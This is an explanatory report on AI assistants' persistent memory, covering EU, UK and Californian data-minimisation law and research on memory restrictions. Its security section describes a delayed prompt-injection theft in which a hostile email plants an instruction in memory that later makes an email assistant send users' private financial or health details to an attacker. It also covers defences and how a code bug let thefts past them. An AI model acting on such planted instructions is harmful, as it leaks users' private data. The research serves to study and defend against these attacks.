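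California's rule is looser. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. The state's regulations direct businesses to consider the minimum information needed, the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards. The purpose must also match what consumers reasonably expect, which makes the user studies legally relevant. If many people don't know that an assistant remembers between chats, a provider will find it harder to argue that they expected it to build a profile of them.

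California has no direct counterpart to Article 25(2). For sensitive information, its law mostly gives people a right to limit how a company uses the data, so the user has to act, whereas Article 9 requires the company to get consent first. But its definition of personal information is wide and, as Loomba and Leong note, expressly includes inferences a company uses to profile someone. That could cover "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT inferred and noted after a request for similar bands.

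### Have the recent reforms changed these rules?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, but it has not yet been adopted. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They can't begin talks on a final text until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February. That date now looks doubtful, because in December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest group.

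White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission wanted to narrow. They would let companies train AI on personal data where the company has a legitimate interest in doing so, but people would have a right to object. This would make little difference to memory, because an assistant that recalls a fact about a user isn't training on it.

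The proposal on sensitive data could matter more. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes new conditions that would permit the use of such data for the "development and operation" of an AI system. Recalling a user's diagnosis is arguably part of operating an assistant, so a provider might try to rely on these conditions instead of consent. The member states' version, as White describes it, refers to model training and biometric verification, which would weaken that argument.

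According to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026), the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, support simplification but have key concerns about the proposal. Addleshaw Goddard reports that they want the scope of the sensitive-data conditions clarified. In a working paper of the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objects that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Even if the exception passed, a provider would still have to satisfy Article 5, which limits the data it uses, sensitive or not, to what the purpose requires.

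A separate reform of the EU's AI Act has made more progress, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, the reform's provision on sensitive data covers finding bias in AI systems, not remembering users. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added wording about children's needs to Article 25, but the default rule is unchanged in the text given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25*.

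### A full profile for a spreadsheet question

Suppose a user asks how to add up a column while skipping the rows marked "draft". The assistant loads their full profile, which records that they use the German version of Excel, are planning a trip to Lisbon, have asthma and are separating from their spouse. Only the first fact helps answer the question, because Excel's function names and separators differ between languages.

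In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish regulator AEPD discusses an AI agent that arranges an employee's business trip. The AEPD argues that the data-protection analysis is the same as if an office assistant or a travel agency did the job, and recommends starting from there before considering what the AI changes. Similarly, a colleague helping with an Excel formula would want to know the version of Excel but would have no reason to read a file about the user's marriage.

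The GDPR's definition of processing lists storage, retrieval, consultation and use as separate operations, so a provider can't justify all of them by showing that one is necessary.

The spreadsheet question can't justify storing the profile, because the provider stored it before the user asked. The provider needs a longer-term purpose, such as saving the user from repeating how they work. The note about Excel fits this purpose well. The Lisbon trip fits until the user comes home, after which the provider needs another reason to keep it. Recording the user's asthma requires explicit consent under Article 9. The separation may be just as private but isn't by itself in an Article 9 category, so the provider would have to show that keeping it serves a purpose the user was told about.

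When loading memories, the provider can look at the actual question, which makes it harder to argue that the whole profile is necessary. It could load only the Excel note, or load nothing and ask which version the user has. The best defence of loading the whole profile is that software can't reliably predict which memories will help, as the similarity filters in *PersistBench* showed. "Necessary" probably allows for some errors in selection, but a provider that always loads everything isn't making that kind of error, because it hasn't tried to select. The defence is stronger for a list of a dozen harmless notes than for a profile that covers someone's health and marriage.

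An assistant might load only the Excel note but still be able to search five years of chats. Article 25(2) covers "accessibility", but the only example it gives is making data available to an indefinite number of people. Whether the word also covers data that software can fetch is untested. A regulator could reach a similar result through the duty to keep data secure, because reachable data increases the harm an attack could do. The assistant doesn't need to search old chats to answer a general question about formulas. It does if the user mentions "the sheet we built last week", and the provider could allow the search at that point.

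### Is personalisation the purpose?

A provider could reply that this analysis starts from the wrong purpose, because people are using an assistant that gets to know them, not just buying answers to single questions. On this view, a rich profile is necessary for the service. The argument is serious because companies advertise memory as a reason to use their products, and some people choose an assistant for it. In its 2019 guidelines on online contracts, the EDPB accepted that personalised content can be an intrinsic and expected part of some services. It considers the nature of the service, how the company promotes it, what the average user expects, and whether the company could provide it without personalisation.

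Critics answer that a purpose this broad excludes nothing, because any fact about a person might improve some future answer. A provider could then justify keeping everything, and the minimisation principle would have no effect. The EDPB's predecessor warned in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague to count as specific. Critics can also point to Article 25(2), which directly covers what happens when the user does nothing. A user who turns on memory for a six-month project has chosen a service that depends on past context, but describing the product differently doesn't let the provider make that choice for someone who opened an account to fix a formula.

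The law measures necessity against a purpose, which is a problem because the provider writes the purpose. The Court of Justice has dealt with a similar problem where companies claimed that they needed data to perform a contract. In the 2023 Meta case, it held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" to something integral to the contract, and that being useful or mentioned in the contract isn't enough. The court accepted that personalised content was useful to Facebook's users, but said it didn't appear necessary because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. It left the final decision on the facts to the German court that had referred the case.

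The court took the same approach in *Mousse* (2025), a case about a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket. The company wanted to personalise its messages, but a general polite greeting would have been enough. The EDPB's guidelines give a closer parallel to an assistant's memory, in which a hotel-booking site builds a profile of what a customer usually spends and uses it to recommend hotels. The EDPB concludes that the site doesn't need the profile to provide the booking service.

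On this reasoning, providers have a weak claim that an assistant can't work without memory, because most of them let users turn it off. But the court asked whether the alternative was equivalent, and that depends on the use. An assistant without memory may be just as good for a question about formulas, but it clearly wasn't for the repeated tasks in *MultiSessionCollab*. A court might therefore find memory indispensable for a long project but not for every conversation on the same account.

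These contract cases don't settle the matter, because a provider can use a different legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. It then doesn't need the user's agreement, but it must let users object and must show that less intrusive means wouldn't achieve its aim just as effectively. Measurements of memory's usefulness are legal evidence on that point. The four-month diary experiment, for example, undermines a claim that ordinary conversation requires the full history. A provider could cite tasks where memory did help, but it would have to make that case for each kind of use.

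The ruling that most directly addresses minimisation is *Schrems v Meta* (2024). Meta had combined data about its users from inside and outside its platform to target advertising. The court held that a company can't use all the personal data it has obtained to target advertising without any limit on time or distinction between types of data. It based its ruling on Article 5(1)(c), which also applies to an assistant that uses old chats to help the person who wrote them, though a court might be more lenient there because advertising serves the company more than the user. A default that keeps every chat searchable for as long as the account exists, whatever the subject, has much the same two features the court objected to.

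The critics have the better argument about sensitive information and about loading everything. But Article 25(2) does not require memory to be off by default. It limits the default to what is necessary, and some legitimate purposes require storing some data. A provider that defined its purpose as remembering a user's preferred language, software and format, and stored only those preferences, could plausibly leave memory on.

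### What regulators have said about agents

In January 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents, which Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the regulator's early thoughts. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that organisations may define their purposes too broadly in order to cover everything an agent might do. It also states that organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must have a justifiable reason for the access.

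Respondents to the ICO's consultation disagreed about how much an agent should be able to access by default. Many stressed detailed controls, with the user or organisation choosing at the outset what an agent may access for a given purpose. Some suggested starting with little access and expanding it as the agent proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start in some settings, because context helps an agent perform better and personalise its results. Some also warned that too little access would severely limit what agents can do. The ICO didn't choose a default for consumer assistants, but it compared the approach it expects to the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires.

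The ICO doubts that explicit consent to the use of sensitive data will be valid unless people have a genuine choice. It gives the example of an agent that works properly without such data and offers more personalisation to users who want it. Claude's separate setting for health and similar subjects, which is off by default, is similar. ChatGPT's saved memories did not work this way, judging by the health information that Dash and colleagues found in the donated accounts.

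The ICO also treats memory as an accuracy issue. A false entry, which the agent may have picked up or invented, can affect many later decisions. Correcting it may require only resetting preferences, or it may require a deeper repair to a model. The ICO planned industry workshops and new guidance on automated decisions, with public consultations starting in 2026.

The Spanish guidelines followed in February. The AEPD warns that an agent with uncontrolled access to an organisation's data could process it on a massive scale, in breach of minimisation. Its recommended measures include dividing memory into compartments, filtering what users put into it, setting strict retention periods and turning storage off. The guidelines are for organisations that use agents and expressly exclude domestic use, though the AEPD notes that domestic use may also raise compliance issues. PPC Land's *Spain's data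 watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* adds that the guidelines aren't an enforcement ruling. The EDPB's joint opinion from the same month is about the Digital Omnibus, so it offers no test for memory either.

The authority behind each point therefore varies a good deal:

| Question | Closest authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Must starting settings limit processing to what is necessary? | GDPR Article 25(2) | Binding |
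| Can a switch that starts on count as explicit consent to store health data? | Article 9 and *Planet49* | Binding, and the answer is no |
| Can a company use everything it holds, with no limit on age or type? | *Schrems v Meta* | Binding for advertising, untested for memory |
| Should an agent have access to data that might be useful later? | ICO and AEPD reports | Guidance |
| Can "personalisation" justify a full profile by default? | *Meta* (2023) and EDPB guidelines | Untested for assistants |
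| Does "accessibility" cover what an assistant can search? | None | Untested |

Regulators have enforced the default rule against social media companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Instagram €405 million in 2022 and TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly because children's accounts were public by default. A default can therefore be unlawful even when users are free to change it. But these cases involved exposure to strangers, which Article 25(2) specifically addresses, whereas an assistant's memory is normally open only to the user and the provider's systems. Italy's regulator fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025 for problems with its legal basis, privacy information and age checks, not for how much the app remembered.

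A complaint about deletion might reach a regulator sooner than one about the default, because it is easier to prove. A user can delete a fact, ask the assistant for it and save the answer as evidence. The GDPR requires erasure without undue delay and generally gives a company a month to respond to a request, so the information that Jarin and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT 48 hours after deletion would not necessarily show a breach. The same result after several months would be much harder for OpenAI to explain.

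## How much usefulness is lost when memory is restricted for security?

In the fullest test so far, simple restrictions on an email assistant's memory cut the success rate of a delayed theft from 85 per cent to between 0 and 30 per cent. They also lowered the assistant's average score on harmless tasks from 99 to between 71 and 89. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that writing and retrieving memories freely helps with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings, so some loss is to be expected. Newer defences that judge each memory separately seem to reduce usefulness less, though researchers have mostly tested them against weaker attacks.

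### A theft that waits

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the Trojan Hippo study, simulated an assistant that reads, writes and sends email with each of four memory designs: the full history in the context window, a list of saved notes, similarity search over past chats, and facts extracted by Mem0.

The attacker can only send the user an email. When the user asks the assistant to read their inbox, a hostile instruction in the email gets into memory. Nothing else happens until the user mentions their finances, health, taxes, legal affairs or identity documents, when the assistant emails that message to the attacker. The researchers counted a theft only if the attacker received all the personal information in the message.

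The researchers used an automated search to write the hostile emails. In each round, a language model wrote eight variants, the software tried them on the assistant, and another model scored the results and suggested improvements. They ran a separate search of up to 40 rounds for each combination of topic, memory design and restriction, then tested the best email on cases not used in the search. The attacks were therefore designed to get around each restriction, which is a harder test than most memory defences have had.

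Without memory restrictions, the theft still worked after 100 harmless conversations. It succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of attempts against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory design, and in 15 to 85 per cent against the smaller GPT-5-mini. The success rate did not fall steadily as harmless conversations accumulated, but it depended heavily on their order. With the full history in the context window, the theft worked every time in 14 of 20 shuffles and much less often in the other six.

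### Four restrictions

To succeed, the hostile instruction has to enter memory, come back in a later conversation, and make the assistant send something. Each restriction targets one of these steps:

- **Store only the user's own messages.** The software leaves out the assistant's replies, which may repeat text from an attacker's email. This doesn't suit a list of saved notes, because a hostile instruction could make the assistant write a note itself.
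- **Store nothing after reading untrusted content.** Once the assistant has opened the inbox, the rest of that conversation adds nothing to memory.
- **Cap the length of each entry.** With a limit of 80 characters, a long instruction gets cut off or split, so a later search may find only part of it.
- **Block sending once untrusted material is involved.** The assistant can still store and recall anything, but it can't send email in a conversation that untrusted material has touched.

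The last restriction is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels information by its source and limits what it can influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes the aim for AI agents as preventing untrusted data from gaining unauthorised influence over tools, memory and other sensitive actions. Das and colleagues use two labels, trusted and untrusted, and four rules:

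1. A conversation starts as trusted. It becomes untrusted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves an untrusted memory.
2. It then stays untrusted until it ends.
3. Each new memory permanently takes the label of the conversation in which the assistant wrote it.
4. The software blocks all sending in an untrusted conversation.

The delayed theft therefore can't work. The assistant reads the hostile email before storing the instruction, so the stored entry is untrusted. To act on the entry later, the assistant has to retrieve it, which makes the later conversation untrusted too. The software then refuses to send, whether or not the model notices anything suspicious.

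The guarantee holds only if the labels stay attached to the information wherever it goes. It fails if the assistant can copy untrusted text into a memory labelled as trusted, or leak data through a tool that the rules don't treat as a way to send data. It covers only data theft, not false memory entries that distort the assistant's advice.

### What the restrictions cost

Das and colleagues measured usefulness on seven kinds of harmless task. Three test recall alone: facts from an earlier conversation, facts from long ago, and the assistant's own past suggestions. One tests recall of something the user said while the inbox was open. The other three are email replies, of which one needs no memory, one needs facts stored while the inbox was open, and one combines a new email with facts from earlier conversations. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with similarity search:

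| Restriction | Average usefulness (%) | Harmonic mean (%) | Theft success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 85 |
| Only the user's messages stored | 89 | 70 | 5 |
| Nothing stored after untrusted content | 71 | 0 | 5 |
| Entries capped at 80 characters | 89 | 88 | 30 |
| Sending blocked | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| No memory at all | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The two restrictions that scored 89 affect users differently. When the software stored only the user's messages, the assistant's recall of its own suggestions fell from 95 to 25 per cent, but it scored 100 on every other task. Short entries caused smaller losses across several tasks. The largest was a fall from 100 to 70 per cent for replies that combined a new email with older facts.

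The score of 18 for an assistant without memory looks worse than it is, because six of the seven kinds of task need memory. It is a poor measure of how useful such an assistant would be for everyday questions.

The harmonic mean shows whether a restriction has made one kind of task impossible. To calculate it, divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose an assistant scores 100 on recalling facts, 100 on summarising and 1 on replying to email. The ordinary average is 67, but the harmonic mean is:

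3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/1) ≈ 2.9

As the lowest score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the harmonic mean falls to zero. This is a useful warning to someone who needs email replies, but it misleads someone who never sends email through the assistant, because failing at one task brings the whole score close to zero even if they never use that task.

Keeping less in memory did not make the assistant safe. With the list of saved notes, the theft succeeded 85 per cent of the time, as often as with similarity search, and average usefulness was only 74. Capping each note at 80 characters lowered usefulness to 59 and left the theft rate at 85 per cent. The software loads the whole list every time, so a short hostile note doesn't have to rank highly in a search.

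One of the usefulness scores is suspiciously high. With sending blocked, the assistant still completed every reply that combined a new email with older facts, although reading the email should have stopped it from replying. If those replies had failed, average usefulness with sending blocked would have been about 56, not 71. A bug that *PerMIT* found in the benchmark's code may explain this. When the assistant searched the inbox, the software marked the conversation as untrusted, but not in the place that the sending tool checks. In repeat tests with another model, GLM-5, 2 of 20 attempted thefts got past the block with each of two memory designs. The bug doesn't disprove the argument for the four rules, but it shows how easily working software can depart from them.

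### The best restriction depends on the tasks

A simple average gives every kind of task the same weight, but people use an assistant for some tasks more than others. Das and colleagues therefore made three profiles with different weights. Tasks involving the inbox make up 19 per cent of the recall-focused profile, 40 per cent of the balanced one and 55 per cent of the email-heavy one.

For a recall-focused user, for example, remembering the assistant's own suggestions has a weight of 0.18. If the software stores only the user's messages, that task scores 25 and everything else scores 100, so weighted usefulness is:

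0.18 × 25 + 0.82 × 100 = 86.5

Applying the weights to the rest of the Gemini scores for similarity search gives these results:

| Weighted usefulness (%) | Recall-focused | Balanced | Email-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Only the user's messages stored | 87 | 94 | 90 |
| Nothing stored after untrusted content | 91 | 82 | 72 |
| Entries capped at 80 characters | 94 | 92 | 90 |
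| Sending blocked | 90 | 84 | 72 |

Taking security into account as well, Das and colleagues recommend storing nothing after untrusted content for the recall-focused user, and storing only the user's messages for the other two. There is also a good case for blocking sending for the recall-focused user, because it lowers the score by only one more point and comes with a guarantee, though the score would be 84 if the suspicious replies had failed. For someone who mostly handles email, the same block lowers the score by 27 points.

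The weights are guesses. The researchers tried to base them on real use but found no public record of how people divide their time with an email assistant that has memory. A provider could work out better weights from its own usage data.

The attack results also rest on few cases. Each figure averages 60 runs, three for each of 20 test cases, so a single case can account for a difference of 5 points. The study covers only one kind of assistant, which reads messages from strangers and sends replies. In the published example, the user asks it to print unread emails word for word, which copies the hostile text into the conversation. A user who asked for a summary might be safer.

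### The same test on newer models

Newer models have replaced both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. *PerMIT*, whose researchers mostly work at Amazon's cloud division, ran the benchmark on seven other models. It also tested an auditor, a language model that checks each retrieved memory and discards any it finds suspicious. For similarity search, the table gives average usefulness followed by theft success, both in per cent.

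| Model | No restriction | Sending blocked | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86 / 0 | 47 / 0 | 72 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 / 0 | 67 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 / 20 | 67 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| GLM-5 | 73 / 10 | 53 / 0 | 72 / 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68 / 80 | 48 / 0 | 68 / 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93 / 35 | 67 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98 / 60 | 67 / 0 | 94 / 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted every attempted theft with every memory design. Blocking sending lowered their usefulness by more than 30 points without preventing any thefts in the test. This supports the argument that better models will make blanket restrictions unnecessary.

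But seeing no successful thefts in 20 cases doesn't show that the two models are safe. If the true success rate were 14 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of that result. An attack tuned to one model can also fail on another. When Das and colleagues tried their GPT-5-mini attacks on GPT-5 without retuning them, the success rate fell from 85 per cent to zero with Mem0, but only from 80 to 70 per cent with similarity search. GPT-5.5 also did badly against a different attack that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

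The auditor offered a much better trade-off between security and usefulness than a block on sending. It stopped nearly every theft and reduced usefulness by more than 7 points only with Claude. However, the auditor was tested with the same attacks as the undefended assistant, whereas the attacks on the original four restrictions had been refined to get past those restrictions.

### Screening memories one at a time

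*When Agents Remember Too Much* describes a more elaborate screen, which works both when the assistant saves a memory and when it retrieves one. In the strictest version, a language model scores each proposed memory on seven points, such as whether it could change the assistant's behaviour and whether it comes from a trusted source. A fixed formula turns the scores into a decision, and a second model looks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. Another check removes suspicious memories at retrieval.

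Without the screen, the assistants stored about 98 per cent of the hostile entries and acted on about 60 per cent. With the screen, which the attackers didn't know about, the whole attack's average success rate fell below 12 per cent on three models and to about 20 per cent on the small Llama 3.1. In the assistant the study examined most closely, the screen had little effect on how well answers matched the correct ones. With most models, the match fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

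When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for prompt injections, it caught 85 per cent of the hostile emails that gave orders but only 6 per cent of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. A false email saying that a colleague has a new address looks much like ordinary office news, which the assistant should normally remember.

Screens also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on harmless conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark. None measurably lowered accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. Together, the four increased token use by only 4.5 per cent. But the screen that checked retrieved memories withheld at least one on 14.9 per cent of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, reviewers found good reason to withhold only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question,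 but losing them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times.

These losses are much smaller than those in the email test, partly because the conversations contained no outside material. One of Bhowmik's defences blocks anything that doesn't come from the user, so it had nothing to block. In an email assistant it would block a lot, including legitimate changes of address and meeting times.

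Judging an entry by its appearance or author can also fail. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can make a false entry look ordinary, or plant so many similar ones that they become normal. Some systems instead sign each entry cryptographically to prove which component wrote it, but if an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write memories, its false entries will carry valid signatures. *DriftGuard* (2026), one of the newest defences, rewrites suspicious memories, which could preserve useful information that an auditor would discard.

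### More precise control of information

Blocking all sending is crude because one untrusted email affects everything the assistant does for the rest of the conversation. More precise systems try to track each piece of information separately. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, CaMeL keeps the assistant's plan separate from the data it reads, which limits how outside text can change what the assistant does. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches a trust label to each memory, so anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted in later conversations.

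Information is hard to label accurately after a language model has processed it. An untrusted email might influence a decision without any of its words appearing in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a system that looks for changes of wording, effects on decisions and influence carried through memory. On 400 test scenarios, it detected the spread of untrusted information much better than Fides, an earlier information-flow system. Because NeuroTaint examines records after the assistant has acted, it can help explain a theft but may not prevent it.

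*PerMIT* requires approval instead of imposing a complete ban. A model with no tools reads the untrusted memories, while the model that acts for the user sees only a placeholder for each one. Suppose the user wants to email a supplier whose address arrived in a message last week. Before the acting model can use the address, the software displays it with its source and the user's request, and a person or another model approves or rejects it. A computer-checked proof shows that an untrusted value can't reach a sensitive tool without approval.

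When the acting model also handled approvals, the researchers recorded no thefts on any of the seven models, and average usefulness was between 83 and 95 per cent. The models wrongly rejected 3 to 14 per cent of harmless approval requests. Compared with unrestricted similarity search, usefulness was 16 points lower for GPT-5.4 and 7 points higher for Claude. PerMIT also searches memory differently, so Claude's gain may have nothing to do with security.

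People may approve requests without reading them. In tests on four models where the software accepted every request, thefts succeeded 0 to 10 per cent of the time, so the separation helped even without careful approval. The study didn't measure how much time approvals would take people, or test attacks refined to fool the approving model. Each approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, so carelessly approving an attacker's address once could affect many later emails.

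## Which ways of pulling in less keep the benefit of memory?

An assistant can pull in less context by loading a short profile, searching for what each request needs, or blocking access to some stored memories. A short profile works much better than search when the link between a memory and a question isn't obvious. Search is better at finding a particular detail in a long history. Software that keeps private facts out of the context window protects them more reliably than either, but it also holds back some facts that would have helped.

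### One dinner booking

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant for dinner with a client and email the client the details. The assistant's memory holds four facts, each from a different chat: the user is vegetarian, works for an architecture firm, is getting divorced and has high blood pressure.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts memories by whether the user would think of them in the same situation. Someone ordering food would always remember being vegetarian and might remember liking Sichuan cooking, but would almost never think of Sichuan cooking when checking the weather. By that standard, the assistant must use the diet, might use the employer to find a table near the office, and should ignore the divorce. The diagnosis is harder to classify because the user may want a low-salt meal without the client learning why.

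The table shows what each method would do with this request. The last column assumes that the restaurant's web page contains a hidden instruction to collect private facts.

| Method | What the model receives | What helps | What could slip into an email | What the hidden instruction could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Load everything** | All four facts | Diet, employer | Divorce, diagnosis | All four |
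| **Sort the full list by subject** | All four, under headings | Diet, employer | Divorce, diagnosis, but less often | All four |
| **Short profile** | Diet, employer | Both | Little that is private | Those two, if the assistant can't search the rest |
| **Similarity search** | Probably the diet, perhaps the diagnosis | Diet | Diagnosis, if found | Only what the search found, if the software searches once |
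| **Search run by the assistant** | Whatever it looks up | Diet, if it thinks to look | Anything it looks up | All four |
| **Ask the user first** | What the user approves | Diet, employer | Anything approved in haste | Approved facts, if software holds back the rest |
| **Separate work store** | Employer | Employer, but not the diet | Little that is private | Work memories, if software enforces the limit |
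| **Exclude health information** | Diet, employer, divorce | Diet, employer | Divorce | Those three |
| **Expiry dates** | Whatever is still in date | Diet, employer | Divorce, diagnosis, until they expire | Everything still in date |
| **Show the memories used** | All four | Diet, employer | Divorce, diagnosis, unless the user checks first | All four |

### Sorting the list by subject

The smallest change is to load the same memories in a different layout. In August 2026 Hannoon and colleagues tested this on seven models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7. They used PersistBench's deliberately hard cases, so the failure rates don't reflect everyday use.

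The usual format is a plain list of memories. With fixed headings, a model sorted each memory into one of eleven subjects, such as health, romance, employment or finance. With flexible headings, it could also add up to two subjects of its own, such as travel. A two-level format divided each subject further. For comparison, the researchers tried a filter that loaded only memories whose similarity to the question scored above 0.50.

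| Average over seven models | Irrelevant memories intruded | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Flexible headings | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Two-level headings | 52.0% | 21.0% |
| Similarity filter | 24.4% | 71.3% |

The best format reduced this leakage between subjects from 56.2 to 47.4 per cent, a relative reduction of about 16 per cent. The abstract gives the reduction as 8.8 per cent and the introduction as 8 per cent, but these are percentage points. Useful memory improved slightly with flexible headings, though the change is small enough that it's safer to say they did no harm. The similarity filter prevented far more intrusions, but at that setting the assistant lost most of the benefit of memory.

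Flexible headings helped every model, with gains ranging from 2 points for Llama to 14 for DeepSeek. Fixed headings helped six models and made Gemini slightly worse. No format did much to stop models from agreeing too readily with a user's stored beliefs.

In one case, a marketing strategist at a shipping company asked for a plan to launch a fast delivery service. The stored memories included their sister's death in a collision with a lorry. GPT-OSS headed a section on safety "especially resonant given your personal connection to road safety" when it was given the plain list, but left the accident out when it was given the sorted one. Sorting can also mislead a model, as when the software filed a friend's stroke under the user's own health.

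Sorting memories is cheap. Preparing 500 sets in both the fixed and the two-level formats cost between $0.35 and $6.11, depending on the model. However, PersistBench's lists have at most 16 memories, and real stores can hold hundreds. Sorting also leaves every memory in the context window, so an attacker who manipulates the assistant can get as much as they could without sorting.

### Searching only when needed

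Similarity search loads less context, but it tends to return something even when nothing is relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions unrelated to the user's interests. In one example, a user who talks mostly about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. It scored 78 with simple retrieval and 38 with MemU, a more elaborate memory system.

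Adding a relevance check between the search and the answer only partly helped. The most effective checks and summaries improved the scores by up to 20 per cent, but they often lowered recall on LoCoMo, by as much as 8.5 per cent. Gentler methods kept recall steady but improved the scores by at most 6.7 per cent.

Some newer systems first decide whether to search memory. In *Agent Zero Memory*, a gate judges whether the user's message needs memory, and a router then picks which stores to search. *MemRetriever* (2026) also addresses how to search and when to stop. At each step, its system runs several searches at once, follows one search with another, or reviews what it has found and removes irrelevant results. With a gate, an assistant would convert cups to grams without searching memory. It would probably search when asked about the client dinner, and the outcome would then depend on what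 it looked for.

Assistants can be good at searching past chats when the question asks for a particular detail. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model searched an unaltered chat archive by keyword. It could search up to four times, narrow the dates, read the messages around a match and save useful passages as notes. A separate step then answered the question from the notes alone. Across about 2,800 questions, this method averaged 58 per cent, compared with 53 for the best system that organised memories in advance and 49 for a single keyword search. All three used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. With GPT-5-mini, the note-taking method scored about 93 and 89 per cent on two sets of LongMemEval questions.

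The method needs no profile of the user, but a hidden instruction on the restaurant's page could still make the assistant retrieve anything in the archive, including the divorce.

### When a search has nothing to go on

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found a serious weakness in search. In one example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy matters, but nothing in the request resembles the note about nuts. The model could make the connection if it saw both, but the search has to choose the memories before the model sees them.

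They built 125 tasks like this, most of them based on public safety or legal guidance, and placed each fact in a long chat history. GPT-5-mini handled 84 per cent of the tasks correctly when the researchers put the fact in its context window. With search, the best result was 16 per cent, although the same systems recalled up to 100 per cent of the facts when asked directly. A user who tests an assistant by asking "What am I allergic to?" would therefore be falsely reassured.

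Letting the assistant search repeatedly didn't help. One system could take up to fifteen steps and scored no more than 7 per cent. To succeed, it would have had to realise that macarons contain almonds and then check for a nut allergy. A stronger model might make such connections more often, but the study didn't include one.

Search fails less often in general than this result suggests, because the researchers discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks where the memory was too obviously linked to the question. The dinner booking would have been one of the easy cases, since a note about diet resembles a request about dinner.

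A short profile did far better on the hard cases. The researchers had GPT-5-mini keep a profile of the user of up to 200 lines, rewrite it after every session and load it in full each time. The model handled 69 per cent of the tasks correctly. This fits the diary experiment by Sumida and colleagues, where adding history to a summary did not raise satisfaction.

A profile helps only if it holds the right facts. MemoryOS, another system in the study, always loads a profile too, but it scored at most 14 per cent because the crucial fact rarely reached the model. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) prompts a model to store facts that belong to an ongoing project, a recurring goal, a preference or a constraint. That rule would keep the diet and the employer, but it could also keep the high blood pressure, since a fact can be both lasting and private.

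The main difficulty with a fixed profile is that allergies, medication and pregnancy are among the facts an assistant most needs to see without searching, but also among those people most often want kept out of unrelated conversations. Li, Du and their colleagues don't recommend their 200-line file for real products, partly because it would expose the user's whole profile at every turn. Their test also didn't penalize unnecessary warnings, so it can't show how often the profile would intrude.

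### Telling the model to ignore memories, or keeping them away from it

A provider can load every memory and instruct the model to ignore them unless the task clearly needs them. Hannoon and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind written by Pulipaka and colleagues. With the plain list, it cut the average rate of intrusions from 56 to 28 per cent, a much larger effect than sorting had, but the share of useful memories missed rose from 23 to 32 per cent.

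The averages combine very different results from different models. The instruction lowered Gemini's intrusions from about 64 to 4 per cent, but the share of useful memories Gemini missed rose from zero to 47 per cent. Qwen's intrusions fell only from 80 to 66 per cent. A provider would have to test the instruction on each new model. The private facts would also still be in the context window, where an attacker could extract them.

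Software can avoid this by deciding what may enter the window before it calls the model. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for assistants that take part in conversations with several people. Let V be everyone who can see the current conversation, and A everyone who was present when the assistant recorded a fact. The software loads the fact only if:

V ⊆ A

This means that everyone in V must also be in A. If the software can't tell who is present, it loads only public facts.

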